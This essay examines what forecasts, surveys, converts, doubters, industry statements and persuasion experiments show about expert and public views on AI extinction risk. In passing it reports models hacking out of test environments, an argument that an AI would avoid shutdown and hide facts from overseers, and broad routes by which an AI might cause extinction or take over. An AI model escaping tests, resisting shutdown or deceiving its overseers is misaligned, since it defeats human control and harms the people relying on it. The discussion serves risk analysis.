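They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate climate change. They concluded that even launching every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and the AI would then have to find and kill them or stop them from recovering. Manufacturing extremely powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale might make the planet uninhabitable but would be hard to hide. In each case the AI would need to have human extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, get human help without being discovered, and keep itself running after the people who maintained it had died.

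The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but that they couldn't rule it out, which is a small move towards concern from where they started. RAND paid them, but they weren't quite assigned the question, because Vermeer proposed the project himself. He says the team was sceptical to begin with, so this is also entry selection, in this case of doubters. Starting a study with the expectation of finding no conclusive threat also sets a high standard of proof for people who are worried, just as requiring conclusive proof of safety would favour them.

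The study is useful on one disputed step, whether an AI would have the means. It doesn't address how likely an AI is to want people dead or out of the way. It also leaves out outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith counts these as existential catastrophes, and they would require much less killing.

### How the forecasts scored

Sceptics of AI risk can say that capable outsiders looked at the arguments and were not persuaded. One reply is that these outsiders hadn't looked for long, which has some force against the tournament but less against the adversarial collaboration. Another is that the superforecasters earned their record on questions about elections and prices over a year or two, and their skill may not transfer to a technology without precedent.

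When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. Both groups had given low probabilities to the actual results on those four questions, and the superforecasters had given lower ones.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
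|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times as high a probability. Anyone who expected fast progress in general would have done better on all four, so these are not independent successes. But they weaken the idea that a good record in geopolitics makes someone a good judge of AI.

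The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists seem inclined to expect rapid change in their own fields, and in AI that expectation was correct.

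Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, on average, did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of existing trends. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, which such rules tend to predict well.

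None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. Karger had expected something like this, because the most and least worried participants had made similar predictions about the next few years. If two people agree about 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. A commenter on the tournament noticed that several forecasters with outstanding results elsewhere, including the group Samotsvety, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that friendships within the community could explain the pattern.

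It is unclear whether the superforecasters would have been more worried if they had foreseen how quickly AI would improve. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, more than four times the 0.225% they had given for extinction caused by AI. But the new question covered extinction from any cause, which superforecasters had already put at 1% in the tournament. Experts had put it at 6%, and AI experts gave the same figure in answer to the new question. The apparent rise may therefore come from counting every cause of extinction, with the assumption about AI making little difference.

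### A panel that keeps answering

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project the Institute has since begun, with monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies did. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

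The experts on this panel come from a wider range of professions than those in the tournament, and they agree with superforecasters. This does not establish that the tournament's gap came from which experts volunteered, because most of the panel's early questions were about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, and the tournament's two groups had also been fairly close on such matters. Those groups disagreed about whether progress would lead to explosive economic growth or disaster. For example, the tournament's experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

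Questions in later rounds have been closer to the disputed steps in the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on questions about whether AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion in capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, with questions about AI's overall effect on society and when artificial general intelligence would arrive. For the first time, the organisers also repeated a question from the first round, which was held in the summer of 2025.

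Nobody assigned the panel members reading on AI risk between the rounds, however, and AI changed a great deal in that time. If they become more worried, recent events may be the reason. To estimate the effect of studying the arguments, the Institute could ask a random half of the panel to spend a few weeks on them and then compare the two halves.

### Percentages and odds

All of these projects depend on people being able to tell small probabilities apart, and there is good reason to doubt that they can. During the tournament research, the Institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. This put them between the superforecasters and the AI experts, and Karger's first thought was that he could have saved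 effort by surveying random people online instead.

The researchers then went back to these people, showed them the odds of some known unlikely events, and asked again. The median estimates fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, although no new argument about AI had come up in between.

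The examples may have helped people say what they meant. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez how likely a given American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the correct figure was around one in 50,000. But examples can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the public survey without the lowest odds on the list, several people chose the new lowest option. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

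Nobody ran this experiment on the superforecasters or experts. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the new format would affect them less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, it would still affect both groups far less than it affected the public. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become roughly one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% roughly one in 330,000, making the experts the less worried group.

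This makes it unwise to rely on the exact value of any of these estimates, including the 5% that AI researchers give in surveys. Changes over time are safer evidence when the same people answer the same question in the same format, so the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% is more informative than either number.

Rankings of the risks are also safer to rely on. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100, although they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The outsiders agreed with the specialists on the modest claim that AI is the largest known extinction risk. But they already agreed with much of it before the tournament, when they also gave AI the largest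 share in answer to the same question.

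## People who changed their minds, and people who studied the arguments and stayed doubtful

The paid forecasters mostly ended close to where they began. Some well-known people have changed their minds much more, and those who worry about AI often cite them. Someone who used to doubt the danger can't have started studying it because they already believed in it. That is why, in the invented population, a worried former doubter was much better evidence than a worried student picked at random.

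An outsider can't learn anything about the arguments from a list of people who changed their minds without also knowing what share of each starting group switched. Suppose 900 doubters and 100 believers all study the question, and each has a 10% chance of switching sides regardless of how good the arguments are. Ninety people would become worried and ten would stop worrying. Anyone collecting their stories would find nine converts to worry for every one in the other direction, because there were more doubters to begin with. In a group of volunteers that started with 40 believers and 18 doubters, the same random switching would give about four people who stopped worrying and two who started.

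Publicity also biases the list, because news outlets report it when a famous scientist reverses a lifelong opinion but rarely when one reads the same arguments over a weekend and remains unconvinced.

Individual cases can still be informative, because people who changed their minds often explain what moved them, which might be the arguments, new AI systems, or the people they had begun to spend time with.

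### Holden Karnofsky, 2012 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. His main technical objection was that MIRI assumed future AI systems would be agents, which act on their own conclusions. He thought they might well be tools, which work out an answer and leave people to act on it, as a map application suggests a route. He also gave great weight to the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise, inferring that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to write them down.

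By early 2015 Holden Karnofsky thought the alignment problem was a real risk. He explained the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The biggest factor was a new explanation for why experts had been silent about the risk. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss those topics.

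In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for the danger. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw didn't impress him, and no AI researcher he encountered was using his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

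Little of Karnofsky's change of mind came from studying the arguments. By his own account, the book's arguments were mostly ones he had already rejected. He changed his mind largely because he deferred to other people's opinions and had revised his reading of what those opinions were. This is still evidence, because he had a definite expectation about how experts would react and it turned out wrong. But an outsider who counts Karnofsky's worry and Russell's as two separate opinions is partly counting Russell's opinion twice.

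Technical developments also influenced Karnofsky. As he learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be extremely hard to see how a system reaches its decisions. Both points bore directly on his main objection, and in 2012 he had considered them possible but unlikely. He also acknowledges that as his opinion of effective altruists rose, he became more inclined to believe that they had thought their arguments through.

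He was also less doubtful at the start than the 2012 criticism suggests. When he first heard the case in 2007, he found it fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values, and he thought the issue deserved more serious attention. His answers to a questionnaire that year would probably have fallen somewhere in the middle.

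In 2016 Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy became one of the field's largest funders. If opinion in the field tends to move toward its funders' views, some of the later agreement that the risk is serious resulted from his change of mind.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, 2023

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google and could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe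 out humanity in the next 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of more than 50%. Hinton has explained elsewhere that the lower figures make allowance for people who think the danger is smaller.

In interviews that spring, Hinton said he had changed his mind because of the systems themselves. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Then he saw language models hold far more general knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Identical copies of a model could also learn different things and share them instantly, which people can't do. He began to suspect that digital intelligence was better than biological intelligence.

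Bengio gave a similar explanation in his writing and testimony in 2023. He had known the arguments about AI risk for years but had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm.

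New AI capabilities seem to have been the main reason both men changed their minds. They had spent decades building AI before they became worried, which counts strongly against the idea that only people who start out frightened end up frightened. But Bengio's case is poor evidence that reading the arguments persuades people, since he had known them for years and seems to have found them persuasive only once powerful AI looked close.

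LeCun saw the same language models and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. Two out of three prizewinners becoming worried is in one way a better statistic than any list of converts, because the prize committee chose all three for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction, though it is a sample of only three.

### Where informed doubters think the argument fails

Many people have engaged with the case for catastrophe at length without accepting it, and they don't all reject the same step.

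Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that one AI system would suddenly outpace the rest of the world. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both then wrote. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve itself too quickly for others to catch up. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements spread across competing firms. He does expect enormous change, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human minds in which ordinary people can no longer compete for work. He also accepts that our successors may have values very unlike ours, but in 2023 he argued that this has always been true of distant descendants and that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Part of his disagreement is therefore about what would count as a catastrophe, which evidence about AI systems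 could not settle.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the prediction of explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that bottlenecks elsewhere would hold back a self-improving system, and that such an extraordinary claim needs much better support than its defenders have given. AI has improved very quickly since he first made this argument, which is some evidence against it. But companies have also spent far more on AI, so fast progress doesn't show that ideas are getting easier to find.

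Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith published his comments along with those of other reviewers. Thorstad put the probability that the report's whole argument holds at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Nate Soares of MIRI, another reviewer, put it above 77%. Both had read the long report closely enough to review it, and their estimates differed by a factor of nearly four million.

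Other doubters question whether AI systems would have dangerous goals. Ben Garfinkel, then working on AI governance at Oxford, complained in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours that hardly anyone had scrutinised the classic arguments. He thought they relied too much on a sudden leap in capability and seemed to be based on the idea that engineers would build a highly intelligent system first and give it goals afterwards. In machine learning, training shapes abilities and goals together, so developers have a chance to notice bad behaviour during training. Garfinkel still thought the subject deserved more work, and he later led the Centre for the Governance of AI.

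Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, were more optimistic still in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They pointed out that developers have more power over a neural network than anyone has over a child or an employee, because they can read and change every number inside it, test it as often as they like and correct it whenever it misbehaves. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, which they considered worth some attention. In 2024 they criticised the argument that trained systems will probably have bad goals because many more bad goals than good ones are possible. They said the same reasoning implies that networks should nearly always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, and in practice they usually don't.

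Events in 2026 make it hard to defend calling AI control "easy". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour, and cited models from several developers that had hacked out of test environments and into real companies. Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate could still be right, since breaking into a company is much less than a takeover, but full access to a network's numbers has clearly not been enough to control what it does.

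### Narayanan and Kapoor on bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, doubt that highly capable AI would quickly gain great power over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were "normal" in their sense. They contrasted this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI almost as a separate species. Many readers misunderstood them, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explained that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They added that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. This presumably applies to sceptics too, and may be one reason the forecasters' long discussions changed so few minds.

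Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), while announcing a new research organisation. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people also reform them. They see the same mistake in some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They want a range of defences, with society's resilience becoming central and alignment only one part.

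They also dispute how close AI is to improving itself. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests of self-improvement use, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents try open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and most people on either side have done less to check whether their own views are wrong.

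The argument about bottlenecks applies best to people who follow the rules. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but an AI system that had escaped human control would not, and neither would a criminal using AI. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report disagreed with him most at a similar point, where AI systems go from causing great damage to disempowering everyone. The most important question between these doubters and the people who are most worried is probably how well institutions hold up against something trying to get round them.

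The case for catastrophe usually needs all of its steps, so a single sound objection would weaken it considerably, even though several of the doubters accept steps that others reject. Some of the doubters still think the subject is worth studying. Garfinkel made a career in it, and Kapoor and colleagues are setting up an organisation partly to study it.

### How many close students are doubters

Nobody knows what share of the people who studied AI risk closely are doubters, because those who were unconvinced and said nothing aren't on any list. Suppose 500 worried people and 50 known doubters have studied the question closely. If nobody else has, doubters are 9% of the total. If another 950 people studied it just as closely, were unconvinced and said nothing, doubters are 67%, but the situation would look almost the same to an outsider.

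The share also depends on what counts as close study. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. If close study requires as much thought as they gave it, nearly everyone who qualifies will be worried, since few people spend a career on a danger they don't think is real. If two working weeks are enough, most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration qualify too. Seth Herd's claim that serious thinkers become pessimistic looks strong under the first standard but doubtful under the second.

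### The statement of July 2026

People who joined AI companies to build the systems are in some ways a better group to ask, because most of them didn't choose their work to study its dangers. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them, along with colleagues who work on safety, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement launched with 1,134 signatures and soon had 1,171. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

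This is a much weaker claim than that AI will probably kill everyone. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers asked only to make slowing down possible later, not for anybody to slow down now. The text they signed doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, and their comments suggest a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, its introduction should be intentional. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Like Hinton and Bengio, Rahtz was reacting to the technology more than to an argument about it.

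The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also people who lead safety work, such as Anca Dragan at Google and Summer Yue at Meta. The idea came partly from safety staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". They also report that 394 of the signers, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

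Signing was easier for some employees than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so a junior employee there risked little by signing and may have felt some pressure to do so. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote against the statement's approach the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese article first published by a social media account. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed anyway, which is better evidence of personal conviction than a signature that matched the employer's position. Huxiu also mentions critics who suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to change the rules of competition in their favour.

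Measuring employees' opinions from the signatures would require knowing how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign it, and why. Some who declined may have thought it alarmist, and others too mild.

### The warnings that followed

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) identifies the work as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. Coxon came to build AI and left over its risks, which makes the remaining builders look slightly calmer as a group.

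Two people still at Anthropic then agreed with parts of Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both work on safety, so their own worry is less surprising than Coxon's.

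Marks's remark about seniority is not good evidence that studying AI risk makes people worried, because many senior people at Anthropic were worried before they worked there. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, mentions an influential paper on AI safety that Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. A company whose founders hold a view may also promote people who share it. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) gives a different impression of those in charge. It relays an Axios report based on at least 24 sources at the two companies, some of whom said that executives were out of touch with the scale of the risks.

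Christiano, who has spent much of his career on alignment, was already concerned about AI, but he also came to see the risk as more urgent. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that without any slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

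The safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected video statements from other current and former employees. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that in one of them the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Palisade exists to warn about AI, so it had little reason to film people who weren't worried, and most of the participants named in the story work on safety or policy. The participants insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also said that companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, worried builders have a reason to keep quiet, and there are more of them than the public warnings suggest.

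Korbak and colleagues describe a more direct pressure. They wrote that their dismissal from OpenAI in October had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns as they used to. OpenAI has denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, a lull in public warnings from OpenAI after October would not show that its staff had become less worried. Axios's anonymous interviews avoid this problem, but reporters looking for a story about unsafe models don't interview a random selection of employees.

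### Inside the companies and outside them

The best account of how employers shape these opinions is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were at universities. The other five came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry.

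Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most thought it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, though several others, mostly academics, were not very concerned about it.

The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field (who also ran the survey of 111 machine-learning specialists) and his colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts made in a training programme for alignment researchers. They asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have widened the range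 of views but couldn't make the sample representative.

The interviews are more useful on the divide between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at the companies reported regular discussions of the subject, and one said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics described the opposite, and one said that anyone who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding.

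Participants gave several explanations. A former company researcher stressed first-hand experience, saying that people inside the companies had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out to be false. Some company researchers acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies, which is entry selection. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems will do.

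Each explanation is probably partly true, and together they make it hard to treat the opinions within either group as independent evidence. Participants generally reported that their colleagues thought much as they did. A hundred signatures from one company may therefore reflect a few influential people and a shared culture. Similarly, professors may be unworried partly because taking the subject seriously is embarrassing in their profession.

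Researchers who leave the companies, like people who move away from the Bay Area, could help show whether views come from experience of the work or from the social environment around it. The four former company researchers in the study held mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

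## Experiments on exposure to the arguments, and a study that would settle more

Converts, doubters and company researchers mostly came across the arguments in their own time and for their own reasons. An experiment can present the arguments to people who didn't seek them out and compare their responses with those of similar people who were shown something else. Researchers have often done this with the general public, usually for a few minutes at a time. In the best-known attempt with AI researchers, each session lasted about an hour and there was no comparison group.

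### An hour with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, so an AI chief executive whose plans need human approval, for example, might leave awkward facts out of its memos. Fifty-five of the researchers accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second.

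Ninety-two of the 97 had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five came through recommendations. Gates sent them cold emails that offered payment and described a study of how researchers see AI and the future of their field. The emails included a sample question about AI's benefits and risks but did not mention AI safety, which helped to avoid attracting people already interested in it. But Gates recalls that fewer than 5% usually replied, and those who did tended to be friendly people with time to spare who wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. Such people may also be more receptive than average to an interviewer's arguments.

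About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 answered. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take new action at work. The 15 missing researchers don't affect the 51% figure much. Four didn't reply, and Gates never emailed the other 11, who had already given permission to share their transcripts, which the email also requested. The figure would be 43% if all 15 had denied a lasting effect and 59% if all had reported one.

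The 51% is harder to interpret. The question didn't ask which way people's beliefs had changed, so someone who had found a better reason to dismiss the danger could truthfully answer yes. Those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). The question also came from the person who had interviewed them, which may have affected their answers.

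Gates could have included a control group by talking to similar researchers about something else for an hour and sending them the same email. Without one, nobody knows how many of the 82 would have changed their views over those months anyway, because of news or conversations with colleagues, but gave the interview some of the credit.

During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people who answered a question about it said they had changed their mind about something. Gates, who tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, considers this 41% inflated. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), so they probably weren't just being polite. The interviews are good evidence that many AI researchers found the arguments worth an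 hour's thought, but they only weakly support the claim that discussing them made the researchers more worried.

### A few minutes with the public

Experiments on the public have been better controlled but much shorter. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three randomised experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.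 Readers still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Tone can matter as well as content. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk study*, Johanna reports on an Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles. All the articles explained how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but one dwelt on the danger, another was more hopeful and a third moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk most, and 9% of its readers gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear. Johanna advises caution about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter added that because the study used only one article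 for each tone, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

Studies without a control group tend to report more striking changes. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes research by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. Among 500 American and Dutch participants, the average estimate that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read one article or watched one video. In the pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of respondents said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned. Participants in both studies could easily guess what effect the organisers hoped for, and some may have answered accordingly.

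A trial on conspiracy theories shows why a control group is useful. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a theory they believed with an AI that argued against it, and their belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. The control group's belief fell by only 1.4. Without that group, a critic could have said that people who gave extreme answers the first time would have given more moderate ones the second time anyway.

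AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one argument and answered again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a sham. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it the third most compelling argument, though it was the third worst at raising estimates.

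An appeal to expert opinion, which is similar to the argument from close study, did worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that this was because participants who trusted the experts had a reason to become less worried. The experts cited in the argument put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but participants had started with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%.

In a smaller poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates moved up overall. The polls were rough, but they suggest that the effect of studying the arguments depends on which arguments people study.

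These changes also may not last. The research that Otto describes did not measure how long they lasted, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a trial of ways to correct misconceptions, provides some evidence from education about how changes in belief fade. Ten days afterwards, people who had discussed their misconception with an AI believed it 29 points less than people who had a neutral conversation, and after two months the gap was 20 points. For people who had read a textbook passage instead, the gap fell from 17 points to 12. About 70% of each ten-day effect therefore remained at two months. Changes in beliefs about AI risk might fade faster, since no teacher can confirm the right answer, or more slowly, since the subject keeps appearing in the news.

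Concern also does not necessarily imply readiness to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them, while jobs and children were the most likely.

### Talks and courses

At a roughly hour-long Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a short talk on the case for extinction risk from AI, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people, out of about 180 attending, who answered surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to become more worried.

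| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If studying the arguments steadily makes people more worried, the more experienced listeners should have arrived with higher estimates, but Kestin and Soares found no significant difference. By the end of the evening, the more experienced listeners were less worried than the newcomers. This could mean that a good first presentation makes people more worried than they will be after hearing the replies. But only two experts lowered their estimates, everyone had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. The organisers also asked about previous exposure only after the event, when someone impressed by a new argument might feel they had known little before.

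Courses last long enough to count as serious study, but their organisers have mostly measured careers and satisfaction. A 2022 online course in AI alignment accepted 342 of its 450 applicants. Eighteen of them were working on AI safety at the time, and 123 were about two years later. The course's effect was probably smaller than this increase suggests, because 85 of the 105 additional people had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The organisers think the course helped these 85 find roles sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not otherwise have entered AI safety.

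*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* gives a more mixed account of a course in autumn 2025. The staff chose students from 274 people who expressed interest, based partly on how interested they were and partly on their work on a first assignment, reproducing an AI safety result. Of 69 students, 21 answered an informal feedback form. Many said the course had refined their understanding of safety, but some said they felt better informed without having radically changed their overall stance. These answers came only from people who had chosen to apply, been admitted and chosen to respond, so they are also subject to selection effects.

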